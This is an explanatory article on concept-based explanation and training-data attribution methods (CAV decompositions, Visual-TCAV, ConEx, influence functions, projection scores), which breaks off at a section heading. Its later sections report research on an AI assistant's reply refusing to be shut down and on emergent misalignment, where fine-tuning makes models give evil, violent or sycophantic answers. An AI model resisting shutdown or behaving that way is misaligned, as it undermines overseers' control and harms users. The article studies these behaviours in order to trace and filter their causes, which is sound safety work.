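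$$h = \sum_i c_i v_i + r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad z = b + \sum_i c_i\,(w\cdot v_i) + w\cdot r.$$

The gradient here is $w$, so the sensitivity to concept $i$ is $w\cdot v_i$. The concept's contribution is its coefficient $c_i$ times this sensitivity. The contributions, the remainder's share and the offset $b$ add up exactly to the logit, a property called completeness. In the first section's example, with $z = 2a_1 - a_2 + 0a_3$ and the activation (3, 1, 5), the contributions are 6, −1 and 0.

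The coefficients in that example are the projection scores because the three directions are orthonormal, meaning they have length one and are at right angles to each other. CAVs are rarely orthonormal. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' CAVs for countertop and toilet, for example, were only about 57 degrees apart. When the angle between two directions is less than 90 degrees, the projection onto one includes part of the other.

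Suppose the "stripes" direction is (1, 0) and the "zigzags" direction is (0.5, 0.87), 60 degrees apart, with $w$ = (2, 1.15) and $b = 0$. The sensitivity to each concept is 2. A picture with the activation (1, 0) contains stripes and no zigzags, and its logit is 2. Its projections onto the two directions are 1 and 0.5, so multiplying them by the sensitivities attributes 2 to stripes and 1 to zigzags. These attributions add up to 3, which is 1 more than the logit.

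The correction is to solve for both coefficients at once. Each projection is the concept's own coefficient plus half of the other's, since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5:

$$c_1 + 0.5\,c_2 = 1, \qquad 0.5\,c_1 + c_2 = 0.5.$$

The solution is $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 0$, which attributes 2 to stripes and 0 to zigzags. In general, if the columns of a matrix $V$ are the concept directions, then $c = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top h$, as in ordinary least-squares regression.

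An analyst can split the class weights $w$ instead of the activation. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes one such method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which writes $w$ as a combination of concept vectors taken from linear classifiers. Each concept's credit is its coefficient in $w$ times the projection score. In the example, both coefficients are 1.33.

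| Method | Credit to stripes | Credit to zigzags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection times sensitivity | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Joint coefficients of the activation, times sensitivity | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Joint coefficients of the class weights, times projection | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

The last two rows both add up to the logit but give different contributions for zigzags, so completeness alone doesn't make a split correct. Splitting the activation is better for determining what this picture contained, and it requires pattern-CAVs, which estimate what a concept adds to the activation. Splitting the weights suits filter-CAVs, whose projections are detector scores.

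### What the remainder means

Least squares leaves a remainder $r$ at right angles to every listed direction, and $w\cdot r$ is the part of the logit that the listed concepts don't account for. Suppose the layer has a third number, which is 3 for this picture and has a weight of 1, so the logit is now 5. Stripes still contribute 2, and the other 3 come from something the analyst hasn't named. Leaving out the remainder would make stripes seem to explain the whole prediction.

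The split also depends on which concepts are on the list. An analyst who tests only zigzags gets a coefficient of 0.5 and a credit of 1, although the picture has no zigzags, because the list no longer includes stripes and their share goes to zigzags. A small remainder doesn't prove that the list is good either, because a set of random directions will almost always leave no remainder if it has as many directions as the layer has activations.

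Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, treat the remainder as a concept of its own. Their other concepts come from clustering activations, and each can span several directions. For one photograph of a police van, concepts that looked like livery, windows and blue lights raised the logit, and the remainder, mostly background, was the only part that lowered it. They also define a completeness score for a class,

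$$\eta = 1 - \frac{\lVert w_\perp\rVert^2}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of the class weights at right angles to all the concepts, and they add concepts until $\eta$ reaches 0.5. This score describes the weights and not any one picture. In the three-number example it is 0.84, yet the remainder supplies 3 of the logit's 5.

Rotating the directions until they are at right angles would also stop the double counting. But when Vielhaben and colleagues did this, they found only one relevant concept per object, so the explanation no longer distinguished a dog's parts. Solving for all the coefficients jointly avoids this problem but makes them noisier when two directions are nearly parallel. If noise affects all directions of the activation equally, a cosine similarity of 0.95 between two CAVs makes the standard error of each coefficient 3.2 times that of a projection, so it is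 better to report the pair as one concept.

### Networks that aren't linear

If the later layers are non-linear, the sensitivity depends on where the analyst measures it. The simplest approach, gradient times activation, uses the sensitivity at the input. For $z = a^2$ and $a = 3$, it gives 3 × 6 = 18, twice the logit. For the earlier term $\min(a_3, 4)$ with $a_3 = 5$, it gives 0, although removing the feature would lower the logit by 4. Gradients in very deep networks are also noisy, which, according to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), makes concept sensitivities for single inputs unstable.

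An analyst can apply integrated gradients to concepts by following a straight path from a baseline activation $h'$ to $h$. If $h - h' = \sum_i c_i v_i + r$, the contribution of concept $i$ is

$$c_i \int_0^1 \nabla z\bigl(h' + \alpha(h-h')\bigr)\cdot v_i \; d\alpha.$$

At each point on the path, the terms for all the concepts and the remainder add up to the logit's rate of change, so over the whole path they add up to $z(h) - z(h')$. With a baseline of zero, the two examples now get the correct scores, 9 and 4.

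Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, combined this idea with TCAV, but they multiply the average sensitivity by the projection of $h - h'$ instead of a joint coefficient. They acknowledge that the result isn't complete. For the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline at a probability of 0.5, their formula becomes

$$\left(\frac{v\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^2 (p - 0.5),$$

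where $p$ is the predicted probability. In the stripes and zigzags example, each concept would receive 75% of the change from the baseline, and the two together 150%.

Keeping the size of the effect still helped. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to classify Goyal and colleagues' red and green bars by orientation, with colour irrelevant. Colour was significant at two of three layers with TCAV, but not with their averaged scores.

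The baseline affects what an attribution measures as much as the formula does. It can be a black image, a point where the prediction is neutral, or the activation with only the concept removed. With the last of these, $h' = h - \lambda v$, the integral equals the output before removal minus the output after it, so the analyst can run the later layers twice instead of computing gradients.

### CAVLI and Visual-TCAV

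Two methods, from 2023 and 2024, were designed to show where in an image a concept affected the prediction. *CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) combines TCAV with LIME, which explains a prediction by hiding patches of the image and fitting a linear model to the resulting outputs. CAVLI makes copies of the image with random patches hidden, then fits one linear model to the copies' class outputs and another to their concept sensitivities. Each model gives every patch a weight. The final score is the correlation between the two sets of weights, multiplied by the concept sensitivity of the full image.

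The concept map doesn't show where the concept is, because it is computed from the sensitivity and not the projection. Multiplying the correlation by the sensitivity can also give a score with a misleading sign. For example, a correlation of −0.5 and a sensitivity of −0.4 give a score of +0.2, which wrongly suggests that the concept supported the answer.

The evidence for CAVLI is limited. Shukla and colleagues write that stripes scored highest for zebras in GoogLeNet and ResNet, and grassland in Inception. Their table shows the reverse, with scores of 0.26 for grassland and 0.17 for stripes in GoogLeNet. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, later presented CAVLI as a counterfactual method. That description fits the way CAVLI hides image patches, but the CAVLI score does not measure how much the output changes when the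 concept is removed.

Visual-TCAV, by De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), is closer to the decomposition above. For a convolutional network, it works as follows:

1. Fit a pattern-CAV and average it over positions, which leaves one weight per channel.
2. Multiply the picture's activations by these weights and add them up at each position. After negative values are set to zero and the rest rescaled, this is a map of where the concept is.
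3. Compute integrated gradients for the class logit from an all-zero activation, and keep only the positive ones.
4. Weight them by the positive channel weights, multiply by the concept map, and add everything up.

When a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, Visual-TCAV attributed more than half of the dalmatian score to the concept "spotted". De Santis and colleagues warn that these attributions can't be added across concepts. They also can't be negative, so Visual-TCAV can't show that a concept lowered a class's score.

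In their main test, De Santis and colleagues fixed a weakness in Kim and colleagues' caption experiment, which used test pictures with no captions instead of contradictory ones. They trained networks on pictures of taxis, zebras and cucumbers, with a letter in a coloured square on 0% to 100% of the pictures, then tested them on pictures with the wrong letters. The more common the letters had been in training, the more often the networks classified pictures by letter, and Visual-TCAV's attributions to the letters mostly reflected this. For the network trained with letters on every picture, Visual-TCAV attributed almost nothing to the "Z", which was correct because that network classified any picture without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra.

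TCAV gave high scores to both object and letter in most of these networks. Those scores may be correct, because a network can respond to both, but they don't show which one determines the prediction when the two conflict.

### ConEx

Both these methods need an analyst to supply the concepts. ConEx, by Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), finds them automatically. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak", and a segmentation model searches for them in the pictures. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in at least 15% of the class's pictures and meets a 20% threshold for overlap with the object's outline. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

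Each pattern-CAV comes from 100 image segments that show the concept and 100 that show other concepts. The network processes each segment with its surroundings masked at every layer, so the background doesn't affect the CAV. ConEx then makes a concept map much as Visual-TCAV does and multiplies it by a relevance map for the class. The relevance map comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs to each layer.

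Finally, ConEx blacks out the regions where the concept map is above its mean, and weights the concept by the relative fall in the class probability. If the probability drops from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. The explanation of the prediction is the weighted sum of all the concept maps for the class.

Double counting can return in this last step. If "yellow beak" and "long beak" cover the same pixels, blacking them out credits each concept with the whole drop in the model's output. Conversely, if the beak and the wings are each enough for the prediction, blacking out either one changes the output little, and both get a weight near zero.

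### Deletion tests and overlap with outlines

The usual check on such a map is to delete pixels in descending order of credit and measure how the class probability falls, or to insert them in the same order and measure how it rises. Each test's score is the area under the probability curve, so a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. The table gives results for ResNet50. Grad-CAM is a common saliency method, and IIA is a more recent one based on integrated gradients.

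| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Overlap with object outlines | Correctness, FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.8 | 12.7 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| IIA | 58.0 | 9.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ConEx | 59.1 | 8.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

ConEx has the best score in every column, mostly by a small margin. Multiplying other methods' saliency maps by ConEx's concept maps also improved them, and raised Grad-CAM's insertion score from 54.9 to 58.7 in a smaller test. ConEx's own insertion score fell from 59.2 to 57.0 when it used CAVs built as in Visual-TCAV.

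Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the order in which pixels are added or removed. Swapping the labels "yellow beak" and "black eye" would leave both scores unchanged, so they don't measure whether the concepts are right. Vielhaben and colleagues also point out that a method can get the steepest fall in the network's output by treating the whole object as one concept. Deletion also produces pictures unlike any in the training data. Elisha and colleagues tried replacing deleted pixels with noise and blur instead of black, and ConEx still scored better than the other methods.

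Overlap with human outlines has a more basic flaw. Like the segmentation score for a CAV, it gives a map a high score for covering the object, whether or not the network used the object. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, a correct map should score badly. ConEx has an advantage on this measure because it selects concepts partly by their overlap with the object, and the same selection could hide a network's reliance on the background. Elisha and colleagues present the exclusion of spurious cues as a strength, but it's a serious weakness for an auditor looking for those cues.

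The FunnyBirds test is the most informative of the four, because removing a part from a computer-generated bird leaves a normal picture. Its correctness score is the rank correlation between the credit each part receives and how much the logit falls when that part is removed, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. ConEx's score of 0.64 therefore corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.28, and Grad-CAM's 0.56 to 0.12.

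In a 58-person study, participants matched a highlighted concept to the correct explanation out of five 72% of the time with ConEx and 34% with Vielhaben and colleagues' method. They could pick up to three explanations, so chance accuracy was not simply 20%. The study measures whether people recognise the concepts, which they could do equally well if the network did not use them.

Neither Visual-TCAV nor ConEx makes such maps for vision transformers. Attention in these models mixes information between patches, so the activation at one position can contain information from another.

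### Switching neurons off in a language model

In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) use a concept vector to find the neurons in a language model that matter for a concept. They average the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Large over all tokens of 2,000 hateful sentences, then feed this average into the model as if it were the embedding of a single token. They switch off one neuron at a time and add up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words. They treat the neurons with the largest totals as concept neurons. Since one vector replaces all the sentences, the number of runs no longer grows with the number of examples.

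The vector has two weaknesses. Kavuri and colleagues don't subtract the mean of neutral sentences, so the vector includes whatever all English sentences share. Moving it from the last layer to the input also assumes that a direction keeps its meaning through the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues found this unlikely even for neighbouring layers.

Switching off the top ten neurons cut the average probability of the correct last word to 0.000005 on ten of the hateful sentences, while switching off neurons chosen in seven other ways left it between 0.007 and 0.99. But GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so a uniform random guess would give the correct one a probability of 0.00002. Because the model did worse than that, it may have lost its ability to write English in general rather than just hate speech, and only the same test on harmless sentences could show which.

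The results for gender are more specific. Turning off 11 "male" neurons reduced accuracy at predicting the gender of men in short biographies from 98% to 5%, and raised accuracy for women from 95% to 99%. But a model that always predicted "female" would show nearly the same pattern. Kavuri and colleagues had also selected the neurons by their effect on words such as "he" and "she". The experiment therefore confirms that the neurons shift the model between those words, but not that they store a wider concept of gender.

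On 561 pairs of sentences about Indian stereotypes, switching off one male and one female neuron cut the model's preference for the stereotypical version from 61% to 51%. A model that could no longer tell the sentences apart would also score about 50%.

### Erasing several concepts at once

Erasing concepts one at a time misses those that can substitute for each other. If either a harbour or open water is enough for the answer "ship", erasing only one of them changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, therefore search for sets of concepts that are just large enough either to preserve the prediction when all other concepts are erased, or to change it when the set itself is erased. For some ship pictures, keeping "harbour" alone preserved the prediction, while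 for others, both "bay" and "countryside" had to be erased to change it.

Twenty concepts have over a million subsets, and a strict check of one subset requires trying every combination of the concepts outside it. Canizales and colleagues reduce the check to one run per subset by assuming that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original answer. Their experiments support this assumption, but it is most likely to fail for concepts that count against the class.

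Erasure can also mislead when concept directions overlap. One of the tested methods makes the activation orthogonal to the erased concept. In the two-direction example, erasing "zigzags" this way changes the activation from (1, 0) to (0.75, −0.43) and lowers the logit from 2 to 1, although the picture contains no zigzags. This drop of 1 equals the score that projection times sensitivity wrongly assigned to zigzags. The drop and the score are always equal in a linear network, so this kind of erasure test will reproduce the double counting rather than reveal it.

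## Tracing a behaviour to training examples by projection

Splitting an output into concept contributions can show that an "evil" direction helped produce a harmful answer, but not how the model came to use that direction. When a fine-tuning run goes wrong, developers usually want to know which training examples to remove. Training data attribution estimates how much retraining the model without a given example would change a behaviour. Measuring this directly takes one training run per example. Influence functions estimate it from a single trained model. Ranking examples by projection is a substitute that takes much less compute.

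### What an influence function estimates

Let $\theta$ be the list of all the model's parameters and $L(z,\theta)$ the loss on training example $z$, which for a language model is minus the log-probability of the training answer. Training looks for the $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\,L(z,\theta).$$

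At the minimum the gradient is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The chain rule then gives the influence of $z$ on any quantity $f$ that depends smoothly on the parameters:

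$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A positive influence means that more weight on $z$ would raise $f$. Removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so it changes $f$ by about $-I_f(z)/n$.

If a model has one parameter $\theta$, the loss $\tfrac12(\theta - y)^2$ and the training values 1, 2 and 6, the best $\theta$ is their mean, 3, and the Hessian is 1. For the example $y = 6$, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3, so its influence on $\theta$ is 3, and removing it should lower $\theta$ by 3/3 = 1, to 2. The actual mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The estimate is off because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 1,000 examples, the estimated change in $\theta$ would be off by only 0.1%.

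The Hessian measures the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises as each parameter changes. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one parameter and 1 for another, and an example's gradient is (10, 1). Then $H^{-1}\nabla L$ is (0.1, 1). The second parameter moves ten times as far as the first, even though its gradient is ten times smaller, because moving the first would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

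The hard part is inverting the Hessian, because it is so large. For a layer with $d_{in} \times d_{out}$ weights, the Hessian has $(d_{in}d_{out})^2$ entries (*Mechanistic Data Attribution*, 2026), or about 281 trillion for a layer of 4,096 by 4,096. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to make the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. EK-FAC treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For the same layer, these two matrices have about 34 million entries in total. EK-FAC then corrects the curvature estimate along each of the resulting directions.

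The derivation assumes that training ends at a unique minimum, but large networks have many equally good parameter settings, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore describe their scores as estimates of how the parameters would shift if the model learned more from $z$ while a penalty kept its parameters and its other predictions close to their current values.

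An influence score for a single example is only a rough guide to the effect of real retraining, even before anyone simplifies it. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times to test how well several methods predicted the effect of changing the data. The rank correlation between prediction and result averaged 0.26 for EK-FAC and was 0.98 for MAGIC. MAGIC follows the derivative back through every step of training, so it requires control of the training run and can't start from a finished model. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that repeating an EK-FAC computation with the same settings sometimes gave different results.

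### Why a single test answer favours surface similarity

Usually, $f$ is the loss on one test answer, such as a harmful reply the model gave. That loss sums over all the tokens in the reply, so a training example can score highly if it helps the model predict any of them, including names, formatting and stock phrases.

A single linear layer shows how similarity enters the score. Let the layer compute $h = Wx$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. The gradient for the weight in row $i$ and column $j$ is $g_i x_j$, so without the Hessian the dot product of a test gradient and a training gradient is

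$$(g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_{\text{train}})\,(x_{\text{test}}\cdot x_{\text{train}}).$$

Texts that share words tend to have similar inputs to the layer and similar gradients at its output, which makes both factors large.

Grosse and colleagues ranked training texts by their influence on a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 top-ranked texts all shared short strings of tokens with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", and included passages on Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top-ranked text was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay. Matching texts by surface similarity is thus partly a weakness of small models. Most work with projection scores uses models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which fall between these two sizes.

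Facts show a similar pattern. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on Wikipedia and examined the ten most influential sentences for facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". Only 19% of these sentences mentioned both entities, while 66% mentioned just one. This is partly reasonable, because sentences that mention just one entity are far more common and a model can learn from them which answers are likely.

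One remedy is to subtract the influence on a wrong answer that differs from the right one only in the property of interest, so that everything the two answers share cancels. Sindlinger and colleagues needed this contrast for two of the four grammatical phenomena they tested, because ranking by the correct sentence alone wasn't enough. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) use a similar contrast for harmful behaviour. They sample ten answers to each question, have another model score them for alignment, subtract the question's mean score from each score, and weight each answer's gradient by the result. With only two answers, scoring 2 and 8, the weights would be −3 and 3, and whatever the gradients have in common would cancel.

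### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, published in February 2026, change the target instead. In place of the loss on a test answer they use its projection score, $f = v\cdot h_{\text{test}}$, where $v$ is a CAV for a trait such as "evil" and $h_{\text{test}}$ is the activation on the test text. The influence is then

$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta (v\cdot h_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z).$$

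It estimates how much the concept's activation on the test text would rise if $z$ were given more weight. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* instead studies which examples a network learns the concept from.

In one example, a model fine-tuned on extreme opinions answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks, privacy and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many directions people can try to interpret. Ordinary influence functions ranked groups about legal terms, tax relief and food highest, while Concept Influence favoured groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. The top group's score was nearly 2,000 times as large as with influence functions, but that ratio means little because influence functions measure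 effects on a loss and Concept Influence measures effects on an activation, which has different units.

Concept Influence still needs a test text, because the gradient of the projection depends on the input. It can't detect changes in layers after the CAV's layer, because those layers' parameters don't affect $h_{\text{test}}$. It also depends on concept alignment. If the "evil" CAV partly represents rude language, rude but harmless examples will score highly.

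Kowal and colleagues compared projection with influence functions that had a fairly weak target, the one or five most evil answers the model gave. Averaging the gradients of five such answers keeps the style and format they share. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a CAV is a better target than the weighted set of good and bad answers that Paulo and colleagues use.

### Removing the gradients

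The projection scores come from simplifying Concept Influence. Let $J_{\text{test}}$ be the matrix of rates at which each number in the test activation changes with each parameter, and $J_{\text{train}}$ the same for the training text. With $g$ for the gradient of the training loss with respect to the training activation, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta(v\cdot h_{\text{test}}) = J_{\text{test}}^\top v, \qquad \nabla_\theta L(z) = J_{\text{train}}^\top g.$$

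The second equation covers only the parameters up to the chosen layer, because later parameters can't affect the target. Both equations use a single activation for each text, so the analyst also has to choose a pooling method.

**Replace the Hessian with the identity matrix.** The influence becomes

$$I_v(z) \approx -v^\top M g, \qquad M = J_{\text{test}}\,J_{\text{train}}^\top.$$

This ignores curvature, but $-v^\top M g$ is still the rate at which plain gradient descent on $z$ would start to raise the test text's activation along the concept vector $v$. One step with a small step size $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta J_{\text{train}}^\top g$ and hence the test activation by about $-\eta M g$.

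The effect of omitting the Hessian depends on the setting. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods on models trained from scratch, and the one with no curvature correction was consistently the weakest. But when Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice, gradient similarity without a Hessian did almost as well as EK-FAC. This last setting is the closest to how people use projection scores, so omitting the Hessian is probably the least damaging simplification.

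**Replace $M$ with the identity matrix.** This leaves

$$I_v(z) \approx -v\cdot g.$$

The assumption is that training changes the activation on the test text in the same way as it changes the activation on the training text. This would be exactly true if training could only add one constant vector to the layer's activations, because both $J$ matrices would then be the identity. Real fine-tuning is sometimes close to this. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied models that generalise surprisingly far from their fine-tuning data. In many cases, LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, had essentially added a constant vector.

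For the linear layer $h = Wx$, by contrast, $M$ is the identity multiplied by $x_{\text{test}}\cdot x_{\text{train}}$. Suppose two examples have the same $-v\cdot g$, but this dot product is 10 for one and 0.1 for the other. A training step on the first would raise the concept on the test text 100 times as much, but the simplified score is the same for both. Dropping $M$ removes the test text from the formula. This removes the bias towards similar wording, but also any information about which examples are relevant to the situation being tested. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also attributes behaviour using gradients with respect to activations, but keeps the gradients.

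**Replace the gradient with a difference of activations.** Let $x$ be the training prompt, $y$ the training answer and $y'$ the answer the model itself gives before fine-tuning. The projection difference is

$$v\cdot\bigl[h(x,y) - h(x,y')\bigr].$$

Kowal and colleagues take this score from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. The argument for the substitution is that reducing the training loss moves the model away from its own answer and towards the training answer, so $-g$ should point roughly from the activation for the model's answer to the activation for the training answer. If the loss were half the squared distance between these activations, $-g$ would equal their difference exactly. The actual loss depends on token probabilities, so this equality doesn't hold. The two activations also come from different texts, while $g$ describes small changes to the activation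 on a single text.

This last substitution is a heuristic, because nothing in the derivation limits how far the difference of activations can be from $-g$. The replacements for the two matrices are also approximations, but they are exact under specific conditions, even if those conditions rarely hold. Kowal and colleagues call the projection methods first-order approximations of Concept Influence, which is too strong a claim for the final formula. They found that the scores from Concept Influence, projection difference and the vector filter nearly always correlated more strongly with one another than the two projection scores did with ordinary influence functions. That fits the derivation, but all three methods use the same CAV, which could by itself produce much of the agreement.

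Retraining the model on filtered data tests whether the scores find the examples that caused the behaviour, but reports of such tests conflict. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a large reduction in a harmful behaviour after filtering, while in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* no attribution method beat random filtering on most behaviours.

### Checking the sign

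The minus sign is easy to omit by mistake. If $f$ is the loss on a test answer, an example that supports the answer lowers $f$ and has a negative influence. Many papers, including that of Sindlinger and colleagues, leave out the minus sign so that supporting examples score positive. If $f$ is the activation of a concept, supporting examples raise $f$, so they score positive only if the minus sign is kept.

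Kowal and colleagues begin their derivation with the minus sign but drop it when they change the target from a loss to a concept. They later equate $g$, instead of $-g$, with the difference between the training answer and the model's own answer. The two sign errors cancel, so the final formulas for the projection difference and the vector filter are correct. But anyone who implemented the printed formula for Concept Influence, or the intermediate score $v\cdot g$, would rank the examples in reverse order.

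A model with a single activation is enough to check this. Let the activation be $h = 2$, the CAV be $v = 1$ and the training loss be $\tfrac12(h-5)^2$. Training will raise $h$ towards 5, so the score should be positive. The gradient is $g = h - 5 = -3$, so $v\cdot g = -3$ and $-v\cdot g = 3$. The difference between the target and current activations, $5 - 2$, is also 3.

### The vector filter

The vector filter drops the model's own answer and ranks training examples by

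$$v\cdot h(x,y),$$

the ordinary projection score of the training answer. Take $v = (1, 0)$ and two examples:

| Example | Training answer | Model's own answer | Vector filter | Projection difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| B | (4, 0) | (4, 1) | 4 | 0 |

The two scores rank the examples in opposite orders. B contains more of the concept, but the model's own answer to that prompt already contains just as much, so training on B is unlikely to increase the trait. A contains less, but training on it would move the model further from its current behaviour.

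The vector filter score equals the projection difference plus the projection score of the model's own answer, here 2 + 1 for A and 0 + 4 for B. If the model's own answers all scored the same, the two methods would rank the examples identically. The rankings differ when some prompts draw out the trait and others don't, for example in a dataset that mixes questions about revenge with arithmetic. Centring the filter scores doesn't fix this because it leaves their order unchanged. An analyst can generate the model's own answers for a few hundred prompts and compare the two rankings before deciding whether the filter is good enough for the rest.

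The projection difference depends partly on chance, because a language model usually samples its answers at random. If the model answers prompt A again and the new activation scores 2 instead of 1, the difference falls from 2 to 1 even though neither the model nor the training example has changed. Averaging over several answers reduces this noise but takes more time.

### Computing costs

Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 training examples:

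| Method | Time | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 s | 20.4 times |
| Projection difference | 142 s | 8.2 times |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s | 1.0 times |
| Influence function | 1,161 s | 1 |

If the times grow in proportion to the data, 100,000 examples would take 1.6 hours with the vector filter, 3.9 hours with the projection difference and 32.5 hours with Concept Influence. The projection difference takes longer than the vector filter mostly because it requires generating the model's own answers. Concept Influence takes as long as an ordinary influence function because, despite its different target, it still needs a gradient for every training example.

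The times for the two gradient methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of time and memory, so the real gap is larger for a single analysis. The EK-FAC matrices came from 5,000 training examples by default, and the software saved them for reuse, so the added time per query falls as the number of queries grows. The timings also exclude fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues computed the gradient scores with test answers from the fine-tuned model, whereas both projection scores need only the model from before fine-tuning. Developers can therefore use projection scores to screen a dataset before training on it.

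Projection's advantage over gradient-based methods grows when an analyst tests several traits, because once the activations are stored, each new CAV takes only one dot product per example. Gradients can be stored too, as in Quirke and colleagues' software, but they take up far more space unless the analyst compresses them or trains only a small set of added weights, as with LoRA. Compression can reduce accuracy. In their test on GPT-2, a method that compresses gradients before storing them reached a correlation of 0.18 with retraining, compared with 0.26 for uncompressed EK-FAC.

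## What retraining shows about projection-based data attribution

The best evidence for or against the projection scores comes from training the model again on different data. The test has four steps:

1. Rank the training examples by their scores.
2. Remove the top-ranked part, such as the top 20%.
3. Train again from the same starting model.
4. Measure how often the behaviour occurs.

If the ranking is good, retraining without the highest-ranked examples should make the behaviour rarer than retraining without the same number of randomly chosen examples. The random baseline is necessary because a smaller dataset also changes the model less. Removing the lowest-ranked examples should make the behaviour more common. Results also vary between training runs on the same data, so each condition needs several random seeds.

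Most of these tests use emergent misalignment, in which training on bad data from one narrow area causes bad behaviour in many others. For example, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on wrong career advice. They asked it 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to put out burning oil. A judge model rated over 95% of the answers as aligned before fine-tuning, and more than 40% as misaligned afterwards. Good advice on the same topics doesn't have a comparable effect. One explanation is that the bad data strengthens a harmful persona that the model learned in earlier training. If so, a CAV for "evil" is a natural tool for finding the training examples that caused the misalignment.

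### Four half-benign datasets

Kowal and colleagues ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. Their four datasets contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and wrong solutions to GSM8K school mathematics problems, and half of each dataset was benign. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA for one pass through the data, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for "evil" or sycophancy. They compared the vector filter, projection difference, Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions.

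| Model and trait | Result of filtering and retraining |
|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The projection methods beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter failed on mathematics. |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Projection difference and Concept Influence beat influence functions on all four datasets. Projection difference did best on opinions and medical advice. |
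| Llama, evil | The three methods that use a CAV beat influence functions. Insecure code caused no misalignment, so there was nothing to filter out. |
| Llama, sycophancy | The three methods that use a CAV beat influence functions. The vector filter did especially well on opinions and medical advice. |

Kowal and colleagues suggest that projection difference did well on sycophancy because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, scoring about 5, so subtracting its own answers made a difference.

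In the most striking result, training Qwen on the full insecure-code dataset gave an evil score of about 1, while training on a small top-ranked subset gave about 10. Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can dominate misalignment. But half of the full dataset was benign, so a ranking that only separated insecure code from benign code would still select a subset that was almost entirely insecure. Comparing the subset with an equally large random sample of only the insecure examples would show whether some of them matter more than others.

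The rankings also differed considerably between methods. Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions both use gradients, but their scores correlated at only 0.37–0.45 on three of the datasets, and the medical advice dataset didn't fit this pattern. Whether the target was the single most evil answer or the top five made little difference.

### Why the vector filter failed on mathematics

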